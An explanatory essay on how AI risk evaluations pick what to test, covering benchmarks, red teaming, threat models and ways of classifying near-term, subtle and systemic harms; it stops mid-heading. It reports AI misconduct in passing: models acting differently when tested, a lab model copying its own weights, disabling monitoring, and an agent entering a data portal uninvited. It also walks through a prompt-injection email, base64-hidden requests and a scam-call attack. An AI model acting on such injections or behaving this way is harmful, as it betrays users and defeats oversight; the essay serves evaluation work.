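# Choosing What AI Risk Evaluations Test: Near-Term Concrete Harms and Less Obvious Failures

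## What AI risk evaluations are and what their scope decides

An AI risk evaluation is a structured attempt to find out whether an AI system could cause harm, how likely that is and how bad it would be. Companies run these evaluations before releasing a model, governments run them on the most capable models, and academics run them on whatever they can access. No evaluation can test everything. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing describes a "combinatorial explosion" of components and situations that evaluators might want to test with limited time and money. Evaluators therefore choose a scope, which is the set of harms, systems, users and conditions they will cover.

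People in the field disagree about what AI risk evaluations should cover. Some would spend most of the effort on harms that testers can describe exactly and that could happen with today's systems. Others reply that this leaves out failures that build up slowly, arise from many uses together, or were not anticipated.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk, which people often use interchangeably in ordinary speech. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a wet floor. Harm is the resulting injury, such as a wrist broken in a fall. Risk combines the probability of an event, such as the fall, with the magnitude of its consequences, and NIST (2025) uses the word in this sense.

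Much of what is called risk evaluation measures hazards rather than risk. A tester who gets a chatbot to explain how to pick a lock has found a hazard. The risk depends on how many people ask, how many of them act on the answer, and whether they could have found it elsewhere. Risk also rises with usage, so an error that occurs once in a million conversations will occur about ten times a day in a product that handles ten million conversations daily.

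In older safety-critical industries, a test result is only one part of the argument that a system is safe. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe the usual process, in which engineers identify hazards, assess and control the risk from each, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring the system after release. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test flights succeeded. They think developers of advanced AI rely too heavily on having found no problems at release.

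### The instruments

In NIST's outline, testing is one of several methods of evaluation. Evaluation means judging a system against criteria, and it can also include interviews or observation. A test measures something definite using a strictly specified, repeatable procedure.

The cheapest common evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a rule for grading the answers. Another AI model often does the grading. Benchmarks are attractive because they offer scale and consistency, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Testers see only how a system answers questions that somebody thought of in advance.

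In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a typical exercise in which testers receive a list of things the model must not do, then try different prompting strategies until it does one of them. A success proves that a weakness exists and gives some idea of how much effort it took to find, but little idea of how often ordinary users will encounter it. The model may still have weaknesses even if every attack fails.

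A capability evaluation measures what a system can do when testers help it do its best, with tools, better prompts or repeated attempts. It is useful for assessing risk only if the abilities it measures are linked to harm. OpenAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), asks for evaluations of capabilities that "closely track the potential for severe harm". CSET found that people often use "red teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. This is a problem because a model's refusals don't show how capable it is. A model that refuses reliably may still have dangerous abilities, and even a weak model may refuse nothing.

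Finally, evaluators can study real use through field trials, surveys, conversation logs or incident records. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for instance, draws on the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and sorts media-reported incidents from January 2020 to August 2026 by type of harm. Such records can reveal harms that nobody tested for, but only after the harms have occurred and journalists have reported them. Studying real use is also becoming more valuable because some models can now tell an evaluation from ordinary deployment and change their behaviour, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports.

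A NIST pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) helps show how much the choice of instrument matters, because it used three on the same applications. Scripted prompts served as the benchmark, human red teamers tried to break each application's rules, and field testers used the application for an ordinary purpose. The scores below run up to 10, and higher means more risk.

| Application and task | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
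|---|---|---|---|
| A: planning a trip | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B: discussing a TV series without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C: planning a meal | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each application got its worst score from a different instrument. Scripted prompts alone would have made the trip planner look almost faultless and the meal planner look by far the worst. NIST warns against comparing applications because their tasks differ, and the three instruments used partly different questions, so the differences between scores are only approximate. The meal planner probably scored 6.30 because its script included more hard cases than a normal evening would. The script's eight prompts included a nut allergy, a coeliac guest and a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", whereas field testers planned meals of their own choosing.

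### A threat model, by example

Before testing for a harm, evaluators need a rough threat model, which is an account of who or what could cause the harm, by what steps and with what resources.

Suppose an email assistant can read its owner's inbox and send messages. A scammer who has no access to the assistant, only the owner's address, sends an email. Buried in it is an instruction for any AI reading the message to forward the latest bank statement to him. When the owner asks for a summary of new mail, the assistant follows the instruction as if the owner had written it and sends the statement. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

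With the threat model written out like that, testers can separately check whether the mail filter lets the message through, whether the model follows instructions it finds inside an email, and whether the assistant can send attachments to a stranger without asking first. A red team that types harmful requests into the bare model's chat window would check none of this, because in that set-up the attacker is the user. More generally, CSET says that where data flows between a model and other services, attacks on the model alone will not expose the failures that arise from their interaction.

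A threat model can also describe an accident. The same assistant could misread a thread and send a confidential draft to the wrong colleague.

### One chatbot, three scopes

Scope is a separate choice from method. Imagine a school district that wants to buy a tutoring chatbot for its fourteen-year-olds. (The chatbot and its results are invented.)

One team of evaluators limits its scope to forbidden content. It writes 2,000 prompts in which a pupil asks for pornography, drug recipes or ways to self-harm. The chatbot refuses all but three, the developer fixes those failures, and the team reports that the product is safe to buy.

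A second team studies pupils' learning over a term. They give the chatbot to a randomly chosen half of the classes, and in December every pupil sits the same algebra test without it. The classes with the chatbot had better homework marks all autumn but do worse on the test. The chatbot's answers were correct and polite, so the transcripts would not have worried the first team, but pupils had copied the answers out. This example resembles a 2025 study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites.

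The third team studies how the chatbot affects schools, such as whether they let their human tutors go, whether teachers stop setting written homework, and whether pupils with a quiet room and a good laptop pull further ahead. To find out, the team needs to follow many schools for more than one year and compare them with similar schools that don't have the chatbot. The overall effect could be good if teachers spend the hours they save on the pupils who struggle most.

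All three verdicts can be right at once. They can also differ in the opposite way, since a chatbot that a determined pupil can goad into swearing might still teach algebra very well.

Within any one scope, evaluators can still choose their method. A team looking for forbidden content could use a benchmark, hire red teamers or read the logs of real conversations. But no collection of one-off prompts, however large, will show what pupils can do in December without help. A team that chooses a benchmark first because it is quick and cheap rules out two of the three scopes, perhaps without noticing.

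### The decision behind the scope

The right scope for an evaluation depends on the decision it will inform. According to NIST's outline, organisations evaluate AI systems for different reasons, such as judging whether a product is ready for the market, conforms to a standard, or meets a particular need.

A company about to release a product needs an answer by a certain date, about one version, on matters it can still fix. Effects on learning over a school term are hard to measure on that schedule. Legal duties, where they apply, set much of an evaluation's scope in advance, and technical standards work similarly. The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 calls for security testing before release, including attempts to extract sensitive information, according to *Europe's New AI Security Standard* by HackerOne, which sells such testing. The tutoring chatbot could pass every such test without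 anyone checking whether pupils learn. An evaluation meant to inform the public can take longer and cover many products, and it should probably include harms that no single company can fix.

What an evaluation tests also depends on the tester's mission. CSET contrasts commercial developers, who worry about false outputs and banned content in their products, with national-security organisations, which look for society-wide harm. A result can mislead people who use it for a different decision from the one it was meant to inform. The first team's report on forbidden content was a fair answer to a question about release. Parents would be mistaken to read it as a finding that the chatbot is good for their children, but they couldn't tell that from the word "safe".

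### From war games to prompts

The scope of red teaming has narrowed while its name has stayed the same. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Department of Defense set up formal red teams, and a school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to test their own side's thinking by challenging assumptions and arguing the contrary view while a plan was still on paper.

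The idea reached computer security in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency had independent evaluators simulate attacks on classified systems. Later teams also tried to talk their way past staff or get into buildings. AI developers then borrowed the term from security. Less than a year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. The term now mostly brings to mind people or programs sending prompts to a finished model.

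Majumdar and colleagues regard this narrowing as a loss. They want red teams to work from the first stage of a project, when the useful question may be whether the problem needs AI at all. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that current practice covers only risks that are easy to measure, bear on compliance or have caused a public controversy. AI developers are not solely responsible, since cybersecurity had already turned red teaming into a strictly adversarial exercise, according to Majumdar and colleagues. The narrow version also has the advantage that two teams can attack the same model and compare results, which is much harder to do with two critiques of a company's assumptions.

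### No agreed scope

A 2023 US presidential executive order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times. It defined the term as a structured effort to find "flaws and vulnerabilities", from discriminatory outputs to unforeseen behaviour, but did not specify which flaws testers should look for. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined 104 research papers and six publicly reported red-teaming exercises, including those on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria for success.

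The case studies show how a scope can shrink in practice. Several exercises had a very broad brief, such as finding any harmful behaviour. But crowdsourced testers had only about 30 to 50 minutes per task, which limited the scope to what they could break in that time, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Two exercises reportedly involved ongoing work for six or seven months before release, and where experts took part, they explored different risks in more depth. All six exercises found problems, yet none led to a decision to withhold the model, and only three led to published examples of the harmful behaviour. Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater", but they also note that in every case the red teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to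 have missed. Their evidence is limited to what companies chose to disclose.

Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with harms that the survey says everyone agrees are unacceptable, such as leaks of private information, while 14 covered both kinds and two covered neither. Feffer and colleagues think disputed harms get too much attention, but that seems hasty because a harm can be both disputed and grave. The researchers acknowledge that even the stock question about how to build a bomb is useful, because an answer proves that the model's safeguards are brittle, though the information is easy to find elsewhere. The counts are better evidence that testers lack a shared standard than that they test for the wrong harms.

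Standards bodies have not settled the matter since. NIST acknowledged in its July 2025 outline that some uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with each other and with uses in other fields. A year later the standard was still only an outline, and NIST does not plan to focus it on specific methods. ISO/IEC registered a project on AI red teaming in April 2025, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (2025), which is to cover terminology, risk identification, methods and reporting. In April 2026 Singapore proposed a companion standard on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI (IMDA and EnterpriseSG, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). That standard is still under development, with a working-group draft (ISO, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*).

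Official definitions of red teaming conflict. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes it as evaluation by a third party, which would exclude a company's in-house team. For its ARIA pilot, NIST defined it as adversarial prompting or stress testing by human testers. That would leave out automated red teaming, in which one model attacks a second and a third judges the result. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) covers this automated kind.

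Even finished standards may leave open which harms to test. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. This flexibility makes sense because a hospital and a bank face different risks, but it leaves the choice of harms to whoever commissions the evaluation.

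## What near-term, concrete, subtle, systemic and unexpected mean

People who disagree about what evaluations should test often contrast "near-term, concrete" harms with "speculative, long-term" ones. Each label can refer to several properties, and a harm can have some of them without the others. Someone who calls a harm near-term and concrete may mean that it will happen soon, that someone has described it precisely, that testers can measure it, that it is almost certain to happen, or only that it would not be catastrophic.

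In public debate, "near-term" and "concrete" are usually used together. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, which include the claims that AI takeover is "speculative, distant, or physically constrained" and that attention to it crowds out "more concrete" harms. But how distant an event is differs from how speculative it is. Astronomers can be sure of an eclipse a century away, while nobody knows whether the stock market will crash next month. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, mixed the two ideas in a similar way, using "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably and contrasting them with "immediate" and "tangible" risks.

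People who worry about extreme risks also conflate these terms. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), many definitions of the field cover mainly catastrophic harms from future AI systems, which ties how severe a harm is to when it happens. Taken literally, such a definition would treat a catastrophe caused by one of today's models as marginal to AI safety, or exclude it.

### Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions

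The most direct attempt to untangle the labels is Prunkl and Whittlestone's *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), which looks at how researchers on the ethics and social effects of AI use them. One of the works it discusses, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), describes short-term issues as "immediate or imminent challenges", such as privacy, and longer-term concerns as "less certain", such as broad superhuman capabilities. Half of that contrast is about dates and the other half is about certainty. (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves thought it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected.)

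Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the two labels with four dimensions:

- **Capabilities:** whether an issue concerns current AI or much more advanced AI.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects on society are immediate or long-term.
- **Certainty:** how sure and well understood the issue is.
- **Extremity:** how large the effects could be.

All four are spectrums. The paper especially emphasizes that researchers should keep capabilities separate from impacts. A hiring tool that employers already use could keep a group of people out of a profession for a generation, which would be a long-term impact of current AI. A far more advanced system could cause harm on the day it is released.

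They think the field split into two camps partly because of a real tension between working on problems that could be extreme and working on problems that are certain and well understood today. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about the dangers of advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. They read Ng as objecting that nobody can work productively on such a problem yet, which is different from saying that the problem is far off or unlikely.

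Sorting harms along these dimensions wouldn't settle what to work on. Two people could agree on where a harm falls on all four and still rank it differently because one thinks we owe more to people alive today, or to the worst off, than to future generations. Others disagree about facts, above all how fast AI will improve.

Prunkl and Whittlestone do not seem to have revised the scheme since. Prunkl later became one of the two lead writers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is organised around "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Some of these risks have already caused documented harm, while others remain uncertain but could be severe, so the category includes risks from both sides of the old divide. Other researchers have added more dimensions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues for describing AI risks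 by their dimensions instead of sorting them into fixed categories, and draws on earlier lists that include intent, reversibility and speed.

### Five properties that matter to a tester

Prunkl and Whittlestone were writing about research priorities, but testers must also be able to recognise and measure a harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, comes closer to what testers need. It lists eleven dimensions of harm drawn from more than 30 frameworks and laws, with separate entries for timeframe, severity, whether a harm is quantifiable and whether it has happened yet. Neither list includes how precisely someone has described the harm, although a test can hardly start without a precise description.

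A near-term harm is one that is happening now or could happen with current AI systems or their immediate successors. The definition is based on systems rather than years because nobody can reliably predict when AI will gain a given ability. A harm that current systems cause therefore counts as near-term even if it takes years to appear. For example, if companies stop hiring juniors because of today's AI, a profession could run short of experienced people in fifteen years.

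A stated harm is one that somebody has described, before testing, precisely enough that testers can agree whether it occurred. This is the most useful meaning of "concrete". "The chatbot is bad for teenagers" is not a stated harm, however many teenagers it is hurting today. "The model copies itself to a server outside the company and is still running there a day after staff try to shut it down" is a stated harm, whenever it might happen. Testers can even try out part of it now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a laboratory study in which a model copied to new servers the code and weights that researchers had presented as its own. (Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model.)

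An exact description doesn't guarantee that anyone can measure the harm. For example, testers could agree on whether a person with no training had made a dangerous virus with a chatbot's help and would have failed without it. But no responsible team would run that experiment to the end, so they measure substitutes, such as how well the model answers questions about laboratory work. Conversely, a program can score the offensiveness of a reply to two decimal places even when readers disagree about what is offensive. Harms that are harder to measure also aren't necessarily less important. Perset and Aranda note that psychological harm is harder to quantify than physical harm, yet they count both as harm to health.

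Certainty about a harm covers both whether it has ever happened and how often it will happen. Perset and Aranda call an event an "AI incident" if it led to harm and an "AI hazard" if it plausibly could have, so a near miss is a hazard. Safety engineers use "hazard" more broadly. How often a harm happens can remain unclear long after the first incident. Criminals certainly use AI for scams and blackmail, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little systematic data on how common or how serious this is.

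Many experts think a near-term risk can also be catastrophic, which makes it hard to justify using "catastrophic" and "long-term" as synonyms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a survey that typically questions experts in several rounds and shows them the group's answers in between. Its 272 experts assessed 24 risks, assuming nobody would take additional AI-specific precautions. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, the highest level on a five-point severity scale, between late 2025 and late 2030. These are judgements, and experts who agree to take part in a study of AI risk may worry more than most.

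### Subtle and systemic harms

A subtle harm does not show in any single output and appears only over time or in comparison. The tutoring chatbot's harm to pupils' algebra was subtle to anyone reading transcripts one at a time, but it wasn't small, and the December test showed it clearly.

A subtle harm can be quick to find. Suppose a careers chatbot advises women to ask for slightly lower salaries than equally qualified men. Each piece of advice looks reasonable on its own, but a tester could find the gap in an afternoon by submitting 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in the name.

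A systemic harm is one that many uses, users or systems produce together, with no single use as its cause. Suppose most lenders in a country use the same model to assess borrowers. Each lender's refusal of a particular applicant may be defensible, but together the refusals shut her out of credit. Whether a harm is systemic depends on how it comes about, so it remains systemic even if a better instrument makes it easier to see. Most systemic harms are also subtle because a single output would rarely reveal them, but many subtle harms aren't systemic. For example, the tutoring chatbot could hold back one pupil even if no one else used it.

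European law uses a very similar phrase for something else. In the EU AI Act, as quoted by the consultancy Emergo by UL, a systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act, specifies four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
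- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Job losses are not among them, although "economic security" appears in a longer list of examples for companies to draw on. A risk is more likely to count as systemic in this legal sense if a small number of actors can do disproportionate damage. One person releasing a pathogen fits that well, but it is almost the opposite of a harm with no single cause.

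The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risks" for risks that result from the widespread deployment of AI across society, which is close to systemic harm, and notes that the EU defines the term differently. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), listed six systemic risks, including market concentration, environmental damage and copyright infringement. The 2026 edition, which has a narrower scope overall, lists only effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

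### Two teams and one flaw

An unexpected failure is one that was not on the evaluators' list when they planned the test. To see what this depends on, suppose two teams test the same model as a translator of medicine leaflets. German writes decimals with a comma, and now and then the model drops it, so that "1,5 mg" becomes "15 mg" in English. (The teams and the flaw are invented.)

Anna's team hears about the problem from a pharmacist. They write it down as "the English dose differs from the German dose", run 1,000 leaflets through the model and have a short program compare the numbers. The program finds six wrong doses, and anyone checking by hand would agree on all six. For Anna's team, this is a stated harm that is easy to test.

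Boris's team hasn't heard about it. They check whether the English reads well and whether the model leaves out any warnings. A bilingual tester might happen to notice a dose ten times too high, but either way the failure is unexpected for Boris's team, even though both offices have the same model. If Anna emails Boris about it on Friday, his team can test for it as a stated harm on Monday.

The list here means everything a team considered, including what it decided not to test. If Boris had known about the commas and skipped testing them to save money, the wrong doses would have been an untested harm rather than an unexpected one, and he would have had more to explain.

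The case is harder to classify if the team had written "mistranslation" on its list. The wrong dose is a mistranslation, but that heading is too broad to count as a stated harm, and it would not have prompted anyone to compare the numbers. If such headings counted, a team could claim afterwards that it foresaw a failure it never looked for.

Anna's email works only because somebody had already noticed the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody is considering yet, and sharing lists cannot help with those.

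### Five hard cases

The cases below are hard to classify as either "near-term and concrete" or the opposite. The entries are rough judgements, and several could change with new evidence.

| Case | When it could happen | How exactly testers can state it | How well they can measure it | How certain it is | How severe it could be | Subtle, systemic or unexpected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a known pathogen | Now or soon | Exactly | Only through substitutes | Disputed | Mass death | None of these |
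| A chatbot that agrees too readily | Now | The behaviour exactly, the harm loosely | The behaviour well, its effects poorly | Behaviour certain, effects less so | Usually mild, occasionally grave | Subtle |
| Fewer entry-level jobs | Now | Exactly, as a hiring rate | Hiring well, AI's part in it poorly | Mixed evidence | Serious for some people, large in total | Systemic and subtle |
| Loss of human control over a capable system | Disputed | Some steps exactly, the outcome loosely | Some steps, in the laboratory | Experts disagree widely | Up to human extinction | Systemic if control slips away gradually |
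| An agent entering a government data portal uninvited | Now | Exactly | Well, from access logs | It has happened | Depends on the data | Unexpected, unless a team has listed it |

Helping someone make a known pathogen is usually treated as a catastrophic risk, but it is also near-term, and testers can specify it exactly. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Testers can be exact about a known pathogen because they can work from an existing account of the steps involved. They would have much less to specify for an entirely new one.

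A chatbot that agrees too readily raises both a concrete problem and a subtle one. The concrete problem is that it may abandon a correct answer when told the answer is wrong, which a tester can check directly. The subtle problem is the effect of months of such agreement on a person's judgement, and counting how often the chatbot gives way won't measure that.

A harm can be both near-term and systemic. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of falling demand for junior workers in some occupations, though no effect on overall employment. Each employer's decision to hire fewer junior workers may be sensible on its own.

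Loss of control is the hardest to place because the phrase covers at least two processes. In active loss of control, a system undermines the people overseeing it, for example by disabling their monitoring. In passive loss of control, people come to rely on AI for so many important decisions that human control weakens, which would be a systemic harm. Neither is unexpected in the ordinary sense, because Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two of the founders of computing, both raised concerns about losing control of machines. Experts today range from thinking such scenarios are implausible to thinking they could end in human extinction.

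The data portal case is the reverse. Anyone with the access logs can tell afterwards exactly what the agent did and whether it had permission, but a team that tests only whether an agent refuses requests to hack something would probably not have anticipated an agent breaking in unasked.

### Which oppositions are real

Several of these categories seem opposed only because of their labels. Near-term harms can be systemic, as with jobs, or extremely severe, as with pathogens. A subtle harm can be stated as exactly as those in a red team's brief, for example "pupils who used the chatbot score lower on the December test than pupils who didn't". A focus on clearly stated, near-term harms could therefore include many subtle and systemic ones, provided that somebody writes them down and pays for a suitable way to measure them.

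The distinction between stated harms and unexpected failures is real, but it depends on the team and the time. Boris could not have put the commas on his list just by writing it more carefully. He needed to hear from the pharmacist, or to look at some translations without a particular problem in mind.

Prunkl and Whittlestone are also right that it is harder to be certain about more extreme harms. People usually become certain about a harm by watching it happen repeatedly, and nobody wants to learn about the worst harms that way. Testers can partly avoid this problem by testing for the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, such as a model copying itself, but they then have to assume that those steps would in fact lead to one.

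Waiting for certainty may also use up the chance to act. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* connects this to the Collingridge dilemma: early on, the effects of a technology are hard to predict, and by the time they are clear it is often too late to change them. It proposes studying effects that might arrive in 5 to 15 years. That is sensible, but adding another time range doesn't separate when an effect might arrive from how certain it is, and the dilemma can arise over much shorter periods. A school district that waits for three years of exam results will know far more about its tutoring chatbot, but by then it may have let its human tutors go.

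## The case for testing clearly stated near-term harms

The case for starting with stated, near-term harms rests on four premises:

1. A test is informative only if testers can recognise a failure.
2. Harm depends on use, so a target must name a product, a user and a consequence.
3. A finding matters when somebody can act on it.
4. Time and money for testing are limited.

If all four premises are true, evaluators should first test for harms they can state exactly and that could happen by a realistic route. The second and third premises are the reasons to start with near-term harms, since nobody can name the users of a product that doesn't exist yet or fix its faults.

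Wang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, make most of this argument in their 2025 position paper, *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*. The paper is mainly for researchers who study jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Wang, Knight and colleagues think this research spends too much effort on the wrong problems. They would rather researchers test whether a product violates its safety specification (the developer's account of how it should behave), using attacks a real person might try. They also want tests of the whole deployed system, including its monitoring and the staff who can ban a user.

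They give low priority to any harm that nobody has tied to a particular product, so their ranking does not simply put near-term harms above distant ones. They place product specifications above "abstract social biases or ethical principles", although biased outputs are already harming people. They also treat help with biological weapons, usually considered a catastrophic risk, as a normal subject for red teaming.

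### Recognising a failure

*AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a 2023 policy brief by Friedler, Singh and colleagues, published by the research institute Data & Society, lists conditions under which red teaming works. The first is that flaws are defined well enough for everyone to agree when a team has found one. Their researchers had watched the DEF CON exercise, in which more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models. One of the 21 challenges, to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number, attracted over 2,000 submissions, of which more than a thousand succeeded. People can easily agree on whether a card number has leaked, but a team that tests for "fairness" without an agreed definition will probably argue about what it found.

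Many tests measure something that has no agreed definition. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, on subjects from reasoning to safety. It found that 78% defined what they were measuring, but that nearly half of those definitions were contested. It gives "harmlessness" as an example of a contested term.

A precise definition of failure can still be a bad one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of counting a response as a failure if it contains the word "hibiscus". They also found a problem in an earlier study, which had reported that jailbreaks got OpenAI's models to break the company's rules on political activities over 80% of the time. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of the ten requests behind that figure, while seven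 were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

One objection is that people often recognise a failure only when they see it. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), one practitioner described model failures as cases where a human would say "this shouldn't have happened". A small experiment in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) supports her view. Nine practitioners wrote automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. As they graded its answers, they added new criteria and changed what the old ones meant. One participant who graded answers before choosing any criteria found rules that weren't in the model's instructions.

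*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) describes a similar pattern among experts in particular fields, but questions whether they were discovering what mattered to them or fitting their criteria to the answers they happened to see. Fitting criteria to answers would be a problem for anyone reporting a score, since testers who write the rules after seeing the answers can make almost any product look good or bad.

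The objection is right about discovery, so the first premise should be narrower. Testers can start looking without a definition, and one clear example is enough to prove that a failure can happen. But they need to settle the definition before they count failures or claim that there are none, because otherwise they may judge later answers by a different standard from earlier ones.

### Naming the product, the user and the consequence

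Wang and colleagues argue that no single definition of harmful output could suit every product. A tool for novelists might reasonably describe a crime in detail, while a maths tutor for children should not. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues make the same point from their work at Microsoft in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). They note that a model poses far more risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with creative writing.

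"Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" recommends starting from the real-world consequence and working backwards to the ways it could come about. It also recommends considering what the system can do, which saves effort. For instance, attackers sometimes hide a forbidden request in base64, which encodes text as a string of characters. Testing this attack on a small model that can't read base64 would probably waste time, because the model can't follow the hidden request.

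Microsoft's team plays attackers but also ordinary users, including people who are grieving or talking about harming themselves. The team thinks harmful content is probably worse when someone receives it by accident than when they have worked hard to get it.

Wang and colleagues want testers to ask about an attacker's goals, resources and ability to keep trying. The answers can rule out whole lines of research. An attacker with a copy of a model's weights can usually remove its safeguards with a little extra training, so he doesn't need an ingenious prompt. One who uses the model through a company's website may lose his account after a few suspicious requests, so an attack that takes thousands of undisguised attempts isn't realistic. Evaluators often neglect such details. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, which draws on 22 interviews with people who design or evaluate red-teaming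 datasets, found that the interviewees' idea of risk led them to overlook context, the type of interaction and specific users.

Wang and colleagues go further than the premise requires, because they mostly let the product's specification decide what counts as a failure. This gives the developer, who has the most to lose from a bad result, considerable influence over which harms to test. They mention that a company may benefit from an addictive chatbot that is unhealthy for some vulnerable users. If its specification doesn't mention compulsive use, a red team that looks only for violations will pass the product.

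A specification can also omit a harm because its writers didn't foresee how people would use the product. An expert in auditing algorithms told Singh and colleagues that without a good sense of the uses, it is "hard to conceptualize what even is a harm". Uses are especially hard to foresee for a general-purpose model, which may end up in thousands of products. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers without a specification infer a plausible one from common industry practice, but that practice may have the same gaps.

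These are good reasons not to rely on the developer's specification alone, but they don't undermine the premise. An outsider can name a product, a user and a consequence without the developer's agreement, as the evaluators did when they gave the tutoring chatbot's pupils an algebra test in December.

### From "financial misuse" to a test

Wang and colleagues say evaluators can make a vague notion such as "financial misuse" testable by focusing on a product. Microsoft's template for describing a weakness is useful here, with entries for the system, the actor, the methods used, the weakness that makes the attack possible and the impact.

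As an invented example, suppose a company sells an AI phone assistant that small businesses use to call their customers. The harm to prevent is someone losing their savings. Working backwards from that loss, an evaluator could see that a thief who already has a victim's bank password still needs the one-time passcode the bank texts her, and that he could use the assistant to ask her for it.

| Part of the target | Vague version | Testable version |
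|---|---|---|
| Product | An AI model | The phone assistant on a free trial account, with its usual monitoring |
| Actor | Criminals | One scammer with no technical training, a list of phone numbers and the matching bank passwords |
| Steps | They use AI for fraud | He opens an account, says he works for a bank's fraud department, and tells the assistant to phone customers and collect their passcodes |
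| Success condition | The assistant helps him | On a call to a tester playing a customer, the assistant says it is calling from the bank and asks for the passcode |
| Measure | How safe the assistant is | The share of 200 new accounts on which this happens within ten attempts, before the company suspends the account |

Two people listening to a recording would almost always agree on whether the attack succeeded. The testers can then run it again with the monitoring switched off to see whether the assistant itself ever refuses. Wang and colleagues recommend testing safeguards separately as well as together, since a strong safeguard can hide a weakness in another. The testers should also include honest accounts, such as a dentist confirming appointments, because otherwise an assistant that refused to phone anyone would get a perfect score.

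Microsoft's red team built a similar system for automated scam calls. The team wrote a prompt that described persuasion techniques and assured a language model that nobody would be harmed, then connected the model to text-to-speech and speech-to-text software. This showed that an automated scam call was technically possible, but did not establish how many people would fall for one.

The invented test has the same gap, because the testers know who is calling and none of them loses any money. Wang and colleagues ask red teams to assess such gaps between a test and the real threat, and to assume a larger one when the real task is too dangerous to test and they have used a substitute.

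The test also doesn't show how much the assistant adds to what a scammer could do without it. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, report a similar criticism of jailbreak research, that it often ignores whether an attacker could find the same content with a web search. The scammer in this example could phone people himself, so the testers should estimate how many more calls the assistant lets him make for the same money.

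Finally, making the target precise has made it much narrower. "Financial misuse" could also include money laundering or pushing pensioners into unsuitable investments. This test covers neither, and each would need its own target.

### One weakness, many scores

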